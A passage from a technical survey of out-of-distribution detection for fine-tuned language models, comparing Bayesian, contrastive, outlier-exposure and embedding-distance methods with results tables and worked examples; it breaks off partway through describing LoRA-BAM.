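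The uncertainty score is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual samples. Suppose the input is a recipe, and half of the samples give (0.95, 0.05) while the other half give (0.05, 0.95). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69, while each sample has an entropy of 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. For a mixed film review, every sample might be (0.5, 0.5), which gives the same average but zero mutual information. The score therefore measures disagreement between samples rather than ambiguity in the label, and a high value suggests an OOD input.

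Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this score on RoBERTa-large. The OOD inputs were news articles from AG News for the three sentiment datasets (SST-2, MR and CR), and film-review snippets from SST-2 for AG News. The table gives AUROC for the smallest and largest training sets and three ways of choosing λ. Including examples held out for validation, the largest sets had 4,096 examples, except for CR's, which had 3,012.

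| Choice of λ | Sentiment, 64 examples | Sentiment, largest set | AG News, 64 examples | AG News, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior matching | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Search on validation data | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Marginal likelihood, a standard criterion, picks the λ under which the model best explains the training data. With few training examples, models using this λ detected OOD inputs poorly, and on AG News they did worse than guessing. Prior matching avoided these failures, with an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 on the sentiment tasks at every training-set size.

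That is still low for inputs from such a different domain. In the VI-OOD experiments of Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024), the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.98 for a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on SST-2 with cross-entropy alone, although those experiments used different OOD datasets and more training data. The main comparison in the prior-matching study includes no distance-based detector, so it doesn't show whether the Bayesian score is worth using instead of one.

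These figures also do not test the hypothesis about preserving features, because the prior was applied only after fine-tuning and all three choices of λ used the same fine-tuned weights. In another experiment, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues added the penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖² on the LoRA weights during training, which keeps the model closer to its pretrained state. Calibration improved, but accuracy fell on the smallest training sets. When the model was trained with this penalty on little data, a λ chosen afterwards by marginal likelihood gave better detection than prior matching. The experiment used the same news and review datasets, so it did not isolate background shift.

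*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) gives some evidence that restricting the update helps detection. Its experiments used models fine-tuned on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, with MRPC and SST-2 as OOD data. Ordinary LoRA often made predictions with very high confidence. A Bayesian version of LoRA was less confident but still separated ID from OOD inputs only weakly. Detection was best when the model was Bayesian and its weights could change only within a small fixed subspace, and the paper attributes this result to both features. The subspace helped through the average entropy of the individual predictions. Mutual information subtracts that entropy, so a detector that used mutual information alone would miss the benefit.

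The evidence on background shift comes from a simpler approximation to Bayesian inference. Chen and colleagues ran each text through their fine-tuned RoBERTa five times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and added up the label probabilities. Average FPR95 under background shift was 85.9%, compared with 88.9% for the maximum softmax probability from a single run. Random variation around the fine-tuned weights apparently did little to recover the pretrained model's detection ability.

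### A detector trained from scratch

For generative models, there is evidence against staying close to the pretrained state. In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2-small models on unlabeled ID texts and used the average log-likelihood per token as the score. One model started from the pretrained weights and another from random weights. A third, the student, also started from random weights but learned from the first model, the fine-tuned teacher.

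The student's loss has two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities on ID texts, which keeps the student near the fine-tuned model rather than the pretrained one. The second pulls each of the student's middle-layer representations towards the two most similar ones in the teacher's layers. The table gives AUROC, and its last row is one split of 20 Newsgroups, with recreation as the ID topic.

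| ID data | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| SST | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| ROSTD | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 20 Newsgroups, recreation | 0.744 | 0.854 | 0.877 |

The model trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned one on all four, and the student did at least as well as either. When Wu and colleagues started the student from GPT-2's pretrained weights, its AUROC on SST fell from 0.980 to 0.941. They suggest that the pretraining data contain texts like the OOD examples, so a fine-tuned model still predicts such texts well. A model trained only on film reviews predicts a recipe much less accurately.

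Pretraining was still useful as a source of information. Even without the middle-layer term, the student taught by a pretrained model reached 0.971 on SST, slightly above the model trained from scratch. Ordinary training uses only the word that occurred at each position, but the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other words would have been plausible there.

The results conflict with Chen and colleagues' partly because the detection scores differ. A Mahalanobis detector can use pretrained features to detect that a text is unusually long or in a different style. Raw likelihood suffers from pretraining because a model that can predict all kinds of English also gives OOD texts higher scores. The likelihood ratio removes most of this effect, so it is another remedy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CLINC150, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.917, about the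 same as the much smaller student's, though the data splits may differ. A KL penalty towards the pretrained outputs could therefore help a distance-based detector but harm one that uses likelihood alone, since it would keep OOD texts such as recipes probable.

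## Training terms that separate classes or lower confidence on unfamiliar text

A developer can also add terms to the fine-tuning loss to target detection more directly. Contrastive terms use only ID texts and pull each class into a tighter cluster, which is meant to leave unfamiliar texts outside every cluster. Other terms penalise confident predictions on real or artificial texts from outside the ID data.

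### Two contrastive losses

The supervised contrastive loss compares the texts in a training batch with one another. For text i, let P(i) be the other texts in the batch with the same label and A(i) all the other texts. With every embedding z scaled to length 1, the loss for text i is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log( exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ).

The fraction is a softmax over the other texts, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect it. Training therefore raises cosine similarity within a class and lowers it between classes.

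Suppose a batch holds two positive film reviews and one negative one. If the first positive review has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to both of the others, its loss is 0.69. If its similarity to the negative review drops to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.009 at τ = 0.3, and separating the two further would reduce it very little.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a margin-based loss to get past this point. It uses squared distances between unscaled embeddings h, and N(i) is the set of texts in the batch with a different label from text i:

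L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ‖h_i − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n∈N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

The margin loss is the sum of the two terms, divided by the batch size and the number of dimensions. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch, so it needs no tuning.

If positive reviews lie at 0 and 2 on a line and negative ones at 3 and 4, the same-class squared distances are 4 and 1, and ξ is the larger of these, 4. L_pos draws each same-class pair together, while L_neg pushes apart only the reviews at 2 and 3, whose squared distance is 1. L_neg has no effect once every different-class squared distance is at least ξ, and ξ shrinks as the classes tighten. Because L_pos keeps pulling same-class reviews together after that, the lasting effect is probably more to make the classes compact than to widen the gaps between them.

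Compact classes help a Mahalanobis detector because it divides squared distance by the ID variance. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given a recipe, which is OOD, and the recipe lies 1 unit from a class mean in a direction where the variance is 1. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1. If training cuts the variance to 0.01 and the recipe stays in the same place, the squared distance becomes 100. But the training data contains no recipes, so training could also move the recipe towards the class. Zhou and colleagues treat each known class as a substitute for OOD data relative to the others, and hypothesise that features which separate the known classes will also separate unknown text from them. This may be less likely to hold for a sentiment classifier, because its two classes differ mainly in opinion.

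### How well tighter classes work

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2, IMDB, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups. They added one of the two contrastive losses, with a weight of 2, to the cross-entropy loss. The OOD inputs came from datasets for other tasks. The table gives FPR95, averaged over the four ID datasets and five runs.

| Score | Cross-entropy | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
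|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Cosine | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |

The margin loss removed about three-quarters of the Mahalanobis detector's errors, while the supervised contrastive loss made every score worse on average. About four-fifths of the margin loss's improvement came from SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. With cosine distance, the margin loss still reached 3.0%, so the form of the loss matters more than the distance measure.

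New classes were much harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups, the margin loss raised Mahalanobis AUROC by only about one point, to 76.6% and 78.5% respectively. But it worsened FPR95 on TREC-10, from 56.1% to 61.3%.

Chen and colleagues later tested both losses on RoBERTa-base, using their benchmarks for background and semantic shift. These are the average FPR95 figures for the Mahalanobis score.

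| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 82.6% | 38.2% |
| With margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Frozen model | 29.9% | 70.7% |

The improvement under background shift came mostly from the sentiment datasets. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, the margin loss cut FPR95 from 91.3% to 32.6%, and with the datasets swapped, from 47.8% to 4.7%. It helped less with tweets as ID (88.5% to 72.5%) and not at all with Jigsaw comments. About two-thirds of the increase in FPR95 under semantic shift came from ROSTD, where it rose from 1.1% to 11.1%.

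The sentiment results complicate the explanation that fine-tuning erases the features needed to detect a background shift. The margin loss does not explicitly preserve pretrained features, yet a detector built on the margin-trained model could again tell short snippets from full reviews. Either the loss happened to protect those features, or ordinary fine-tuning had kept some of them but let the representations of ID texts vary so much that the detector missed the difference. Training a probe for sentence length on the margin-trained model would help distinguish these explanations.

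Uppaal and colleagues found little difference between fine-tuning objectives. They also reran Zhou and colleagues' contrastive method with 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution dataset. The FPR95 figures below are averages of their results over seven OOD datasets.

| Training | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Task-adaptive pretraining | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 18.5% | 29.5% |
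| Zhou and colleagues' method | 15.5% | 61.3% |
| Frozen model | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Zhou and colleagues' method was slightly better than the others with Mahalanobis distance and far worse with k-NN. It may do worse with k-NN because this k-NN score first scales every embedding to length 1, which removes the differences in length that the margin loss partly relies on. A developer who adopts the margin loss should pair it with Mahalanobis distance.

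### Pushing predictions towards uniform

Instead of reshaping the clusters, a developer can train the classifier to be unsure about text outside the ID data. The target is the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. For predicted probabilities p with entropy H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

KL(p‖U) = Σ_i p_i log(K·p_i) = log K − H(p).

Because log K is constant, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising entropy. Swapping the arguments gives a different penalty:

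KL(U‖p) = −(1/K) Σ_i log p_i − log K.

The first part is the cross-entropy from U to p. For the recipe, log K is 0.69, the entropy is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 1.77, which gives the 0.56 and 1.08 calculated earlier.

The two divergences have very different slopes at extreme confidence. With two classes and a gap g between the logits, the larger probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The slope with respect to g is p − ½ for KL(U‖p) and g·p·(1 − p) for KL(p‖U), so as g grows, the first approaches ½ and the second approaches 0. The table also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and U from their midpoint.

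| Logit gap | Larger probability | Slope of KL(U‖p) | Slope of KL(p‖U) | Slope of Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.052 |
| 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.471 | 0.100 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

When the logits differ by 7, KL(U‖p) pushes them together about 80 times as hard as KL(p‖U). The choice of direction therefore matters most when a developer adds the penalty to an already overconfident classifier.

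### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the cross-entropy version to real text. Their loss for classifiers is

L = E_ID[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_outliers[ −(1/K) Σ_i log p_i(x′) ],

where x′ is a text from an auxiliary set of outliers. They trained small recurrent networks on three ID datasets, then continued for two epochs with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and λ = 1. The test data came from other sources. AUROC for MSP rose from 82.7% to 97.7% on 20 Newsgroups, from 82.1% to 99.3% on TREC and from 61.6% to 89.3% on SST.

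These networks had a lot of room for improvement because they weren't pretrained. In the 2020 tests of pretrained transformers, RoBERTa Large averaged about 89% with SST-2 as ID without training on any outliers, although the OOD datasets may have differed.

The method also works on language models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one on newspaper text and added a penalty that pushed its next-word predictions on Wikipedia text towards a uniform distribution. With average log-likelihood per word as the detection score, AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%.

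A model trained this way may learn to recognise only the outliers it was shown, and some of Hendrycks and colleagues' own experiments support this objection. When they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. On text, the classifier could pick up easy cues that gave the outliers away, and detection improved significantly when the researchers made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the ID data.

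Diverse outliers weaken the objection that the classifier learns to recognize only the outliers it was trained on. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100 gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, and outliers from 30 classes gave 85.1%. Using more than 30 classes added almost nothing. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg as the source of outliers barely changed the SST result (90.1% AUROC against 89.3%), so the classifier had not simply learned to recognize encyclopedia text. But these results are a poor guide to near OOD, because a Wikipedia sentence contains little information about the boundary between known and unknown banking intents.

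### Outliers made from the training texts

A developer without suitable outside text can alter the ID texts. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, do this in the space of BERT's input embeddings:

1. Add a small random change to the embeddings of a training text.
2. Take one step in the direction that most increases the classification loss.
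3. Move the result to a fixed distance from the original, 0.001 in its most changed coordinate.
4. Penalise the negative entropy of the prediction there, which equals KL(p‖U) minus log K.

This penalty is called the off-manifold regulariser because the altered embeddings should lie outside the region that real texts occupy. If they are too close to the originals, the model becomes underconfident on ID texts, and if they are too far away, the penalty has little effect on real OOD texts. A second, on-manifold regulariser moves a text slightly towards another training text and mixes their labels.

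Kong and colleagues measure detection by averaging the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5. The table gives this average for 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 and for 15 newsgroup topics against the other 5.

| Training | SST-2 as OOD | Unseen topics as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Off-manifold only | 55.4 | 6.2 |
| On-manifold only, best setting | 43.9 | 7.9 |
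| Both | 63.9 | 9.7 |

The off-manifold term helped more in detecting text from another dataset, while the on-manifold term helped more with unseen topics. However, lower confidence can itself raise the score on this measure. In Kong and colleagues' example, a classifier with confidences of 0.9 and 0.95 on ID inputs and 0.8 and 0.85 on OOD inputs has a perfect AUROC but scores 0. The gains could therefore overstate the benefit to a developer who sets the threshold on ID data, because that threshold adjusts to the classifier's overall level of confidence.

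In *NoiER* (2021), Jang and Lukasiewicz propose noise entropy regularisation, which deletes, shuffles or randomly replaces some words in each training text and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction on the altered text and the uniform distribution. They tested it on news headlines and on tweets about COVID-19, with text from the other sources as OOD. The table gives AUROC for MSP with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

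| ID data | Ordinary fine-tuning | All three kinds of noise | Best kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News headlines | 77.0% | 82.1% | 92.9% (replacement) |
| Fake News headlines | 59.9% | 76.6% | 80.2% (replacement) |
| Tweets | 41.6% | 88.9% | 92.6% (deletion) |

The results in the last column are optimistic because Jang and Lukasiewicz chose the noise on validation data with measures that, as they define them, require OOD examples. The choice had a large effect in their validation runs. With tweets as ID, deletion alone gave an AUROC of 95% and replacement alone gave 71%, while with AG News as ID they gave 65% and 94%.

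Length may explain this pattern. The tweets average 42 tokens, and the headlines used as OOD data average 10 or 17. Deleting up to 40% of a tweet's words produces short outliers, so the model could learn to treat short texts as unfamiliar. When AG News headlines are ID, the OOD tweets are longer, so the same deletion would make detection harder. If so, the model has learned a property of its outliers that happens to fit one test set, which is consistent with the objection.

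Other ways of producing outliers did worse in the same experiments. Adding random Gaussian noise to the sentence representations did not help, unlike Kong and colleagues' carefully chosen changes. Outliers from a small neural text generator helped on AG News (84.7%), but AUROC was 38.2% on Fake News and 26.8% on tweets. Jang and Lukasiewicz suspect that the generator produced defective sentences when the texts were longer. *DROID* (2025) lists an earlier method for intent detection that adds an "unknown" class, trained on mixtures of known examples and on open-domain text.

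### Outliers written by language models

Large language models can write fluent outliers of any length. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, prompted Llama 3 70B to write them. For near OOD, the prompt included ID examples. For far OOD, the model first wrote a few seed examples and then imitated them. They used these outliers to train a Llama-2 13B classifier with two ID classes and a third for OOD inputs, and tested it on existing datasets. The ID data were online comments, labelled for toxicity, and answers, labelled for harm, to prompts about non-violent unethical behaviour. The table gives FPR95.

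| ID data | OOD data | Best output-based score, no outliers | Synthetic outliers | Original outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | School mathematics | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | School mathematics | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
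| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Training on synthetic text transferred to these datasets. It worked as well as training on the original OOD data when the OOD texts were mathematics problems, but clearly worse when they resembled the ID data. On the two datasets of other harms, the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD texts as ID. When the OOD texts covered sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the ID task also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%.

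Adding a separate detector avoids the loss of accuracy. In a test with comments as ID and film reviews as OOD, the detector had an FPR95 of 8.1%, and the original classifier kept its 92.0% accuracy.

Three features of the design make the results better than a developer should expect. Abbas and colleagues compared their method only with output-based scores, which often do poorly on Llama classifiers, and not with distances or likelihood ratios. They also wrote the prompts to suit each test dataset. For the test on mathematics problems, for example, the generator produced mathematics problems. Finally, ToxiGen is machine-generated, so a detector that had learned to recognise machine-written text would do well on it whether or not it could detect unfamiliar text in general.

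In a small transfer experiment by Abbas and colleagues, a detector trained on synthetic versions of ToxiGen and the mathematics problems rejected all of a set of programming problems at the 95% threshold, although its training data included no outliers of that kind. However, programming problems are easy to distinguish from online comments. A harder test would train on outliers for some unseen harms or intents and measure detection on others.

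*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to create near-OOD examples without writing new text. Each training request appears once with its correct intent and once with a list of candidate intents that omits the correct one. The language model learns to answer "out of scope" in the second case. For example, a request to transfer money counts as out of scope when the list contains only balance enquiries and lost cards. In the full system, a smaller classifier passes on only the requests it is unsure about, so the language model never sees the requests that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

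A language model can also find outliers in existing text. In *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025), the model is given the names of the ID classes and a sample of unlabelled texts, and it marks the texts that fit none of the classes. The marked texts then serve as outliers in training the classifier. Using this method on logged user inputs would supply outliers from the stream that the detector has to handle, but any ID texts marked by mistake would train the classifier to be less confident on familiar inputs.

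A developer might use a language model as the detector if it can judge which texts are unfamiliar. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that a prompted Claude model caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The F1 scores, 85.0% for Claude and 73.0% for RoBERTa, imply that about 84% of the requests Claude flagged were out of scope, compared with 98% for RoBERTa. Part of the gap in detection may therefore come from how readily each system rejects requests, and RoBERTa would catch more with a lower threshold for rejection.

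## Detecting unfamiliar prompts in fine-tuned generative models

A model that writes summaries or answers questions has no classifier head, and its training texts often have no class labels. Detecting an unfamiliar prompt, such as a recipe sent to a news summariser, therefore requires adapting the usual scores. Maximum softmax probability and energy need a substitute for the class logits, and Mahalanobis distance has to use a single mean for all the training texts.

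The model computes a separate embedding for every token, so most detectors reduce these to one vector, usually by averaging them or taking the last token's embedding. In models such as Llama, which process text from left to right, only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole prompt.

The model's answer provides further evidence of whether a prompt is unfamiliar, as in the likelihood ratios for question answering. However, a detector that scores the answer can run only after the model has written it, so it can block a bad answer but cannot save the computation used to produce it.

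### Perplexity of the answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. PEGASUS has an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. The near-OOD texts were news from other publishers (CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom), and the far-OOD texts included Reddit stories and chat dialogues (SAMSum).

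A natural first score is the perplexity of the summary given the article. Like maximum softmax probability, it measures how much probability the model gives to its own output. On CNN/DailyMail, its AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing, because summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles.

Low perplexity means only that the summary's wording is predictable to the model. A stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted" could have very low perplexity and still be useless as a summary.

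### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The paper's alternative uses embeddings. Averaging the encoder's last-layer token embeddings gives an input embedding, and averaging the decoder's gives an output embedding. For the input version, a developer does the following:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the input embeddings of the fine-tuning texts (10,000 articles in this experiment).
2. Fit a second Gaussian to the embeddings of a broad background set, here 10,000 web texts from the C4 collection.
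3. For a new text with embedding z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distances D_in(z) and D_bg(z) to the two means, each with its own covariance.
4. Subtract one from the other.

With the sign chosen so that a higher score means more familiar, the relative Mahalanobis score is

S_RMD(x) = D_bg(z) − D_in(z).

Suppose an oddly worded BBC article has a squared distance of 1,150 from the fine-tuning texts and 1,400 from the background, while a forum post has distances of 1,100 and 1,000. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the forum post as more familiar. Subtracting the fine-tuning distance from the background distance gives relative scores of +250 for the article and −100 for the post, which ranks the article as more familiar.

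The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance, so the relative score is twice a log-likelihood ratio, plus a constant. The score works like the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained model, but it compares densities of embeddings instead of probabilities of texts.

The output version fits the first Gaussian to the reference summaries of the training articles and the background Gaussian to the fine-tuned model's summaries of C4 texts. The C4 texts therefore need no human-written summaries, and the model's poor summaries of unfamiliar texts increase the contrast with the references. The table gives AUROC.

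| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Binary classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

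The last row shows results for a logistic regression trained to distinguish embeddings of fine-tuning texts from those of background texts. It did best on CNN/DailyMail, but it gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores. The relative distance scored news from other publishers between BBC articles and dialogues, which is useful if the system should still summarise some unfamiliar news.

The researchers also trained an English–French translation model from scratch. The relative distance on inputs reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, while perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. On the ninth, legal text, the relative distance scored only 0.39, and none of the other scores did much better than guessing. Nearly half the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any OOD set. The model translated legal text comparatively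 well, so accepting it did little harm.

### Deciding which answers to show

A summariser trained on BBC articles may work acceptably on some CNN articles, so refusing every OOD input would discard some good answers. The same paper therefore proposes selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each answer and withholds those likely to be bad.

People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The table uses Kendall's τ to show how well several scores ranked the summaries by quality. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

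| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Separate entailment model | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and relative distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicted summary quality moderately well on BBC articles but hardly at all on SAMSum dialogues (0.068). The relative distance, by contrast, hardly predicted quality within the BBC data, so its strong result across all four datasets probably comes from distinguishing between the datasets.

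The combined score adds a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and relative distance, so a summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for relative distance scores 110. The system hides the summaries with the highest scores first. On the mixed data, the combined score did slightly better than a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary.

The system hid summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first. It kept nearly all the summaries of CNN/DailyMail and BBC articles until it had hidden about 30% of the total. An OOD detector with a strict threshold would have rejected many of the CNN/DailyMail articles.

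### Learning which tokens matter

Averaging token embeddings can remove the differences that a detector needs. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts and two-dimensional embeddings. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens are clearly different, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

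Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For a learned direction w, token s of a text gets the weight

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t),

where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. The pooled value is Σ_s a_s (w·z_s). With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two ID tokens have products of 2 and −2 with w and receive weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a product of 0, so their pooled value is 0.

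AP-OOD computes the same pooled value over the tokens of all training texts to get a reference value m. It then adds up the squared differences over many directions w_j:

S(x) = − Σ_j ( Σ_s a_sj (w_j·z_s) − m_j )².

The full score also contains a term that is the same for every text, so that term does not affect the ranking. If β is zero, every token has equal weight, and the score can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when there are as many directions as embedding dimensions.

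Training adjusts only the directions w_j and keeps the language model frozen. It minimises the average squared difference on ID texts minus Σ_j log‖w_j‖². Without the second term, training could reduce every difference to zero by setting every w_j to zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum. The table gives FPR95 for scores computed from the input. Deep SVDD, the strongest earlier method for scoring inputs, trains a small network to map in-distribution embeddings close to a single point.

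| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Almost all the gain came from the two news datasets, where detection was hardest. AP-OOD had about as many parameters as the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix, so its size does not explain the gain. AP-OOD can also train on outliers, and its AUROC rose as the number of C4 texts used as outliers increased.

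AP-OOD helped much less in translation. Its best average FPR95 over eight test sets was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. On legal text, several simpler detectors had a higher AUROC.

Perplexity was more competitive in translation than in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable answers. A source sentence tightly constrains its translation, so high perplexity suggests that something is wrong, but an article has many good summaries, any of which can have high perplexity.

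The task cannot be the whole explanation, though, because on translations of texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 in their experiment but only 0.34 in the 2022 one. Both models were trained on the same English–French data, but with different training settings and lengths. A developer should therefore test perplexity on the specific model before using it as a detector.

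### Frozen and fine-tuned LLaMA models

Liu and colleagues adapted scores designed for classifiers to LLaMA models that write out the label's name. For distance-based scores, they used the last token's embedding. For MSP and energy, they used the logits of each label's first token, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed labels that shared a first token.

These output-based scores were unreliable before fine-tuning because the frozen model often did not produce a label. With SST-2 as the in-distribution data, the energy score of the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.37. Generative fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.96.

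Fine-tuning and scale helped cosine similarity mainly with new intents, as they did Mahalanobis distance. The table gives its FPR95.

| ID data | 7B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned | 65B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, banking | 58.7% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| CLINC150, travel | 73.8% | 4.9% | 7.6% |

The model still made some errors after fine-tuning. When requests for a bank balance were the in-distribution data, it accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which belongs to another intent.

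Although generative fine-tuning harmed detection less than training a classifier head, long training sometimes still made detection worse, especially for output-based scores.

Cosine similarity was about as good as Mahalanobis distance with the full training data and much better with few examples. The table gives AUROC for fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by the number of examples per class.

| ID data | Mahalanobis, 1 | Cosine, 1 | Mahalanobis, 5 | Cosine, 5 | Mahalanobis, all | Cosine, all |
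|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.500 | 0.954 | 0.878 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.500 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150, banking | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.964 |

With one example per class, every example equals its class mean, so the estimated covariance is zero and Mahalanobis distance is uninformative. Cosine similarity doesn't need a covariance estimate, and it performed better than Mahalanobis distance when Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B as a classifier for their VI-OOD experiments.

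Liu and colleagues attribute cosine similarity's strong performance to isotropy, meaning that embeddings spread over many directions instead of crowding into a narrow cone. Pairs of CLINC150 requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (an angle of about 62°) in LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.999 in RoBERTa-large.

This explanation is incomplete, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Although its embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a frozen RoBERTa-large matched LLaMA-7B's cosine AUROC of 0.998 on 20 Newsgroups. On SST-2 it scored lower, at 0.919 against 0.990. One test would be to spread out the directions of RoBERTa's embeddings by subtracting their mean, then check whether detection improves.

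A developer should also repeat the tests after compressing a model. Storing the weights of LLaMA-7B as 8-bit numbers lowered its cosine AUROC on SST-2 from 0.990 to 0.960, whereas 16-bit numbers made almost no difference.

### Boxes around LoRA activations

LoRA fine-tuning adds two narrow matrices to a layer. The first compresses the layer's input into a short vector, and the second expands it again. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, use the short vector for detection because it belongs to the part of the model that fine-tuning changed. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 medical exam questions, using vectors of 32 numbers. The detector works as follows:

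1. Compute the short vector for every training question and group the vectors into clusters.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value in every dimension. These limits form a box.
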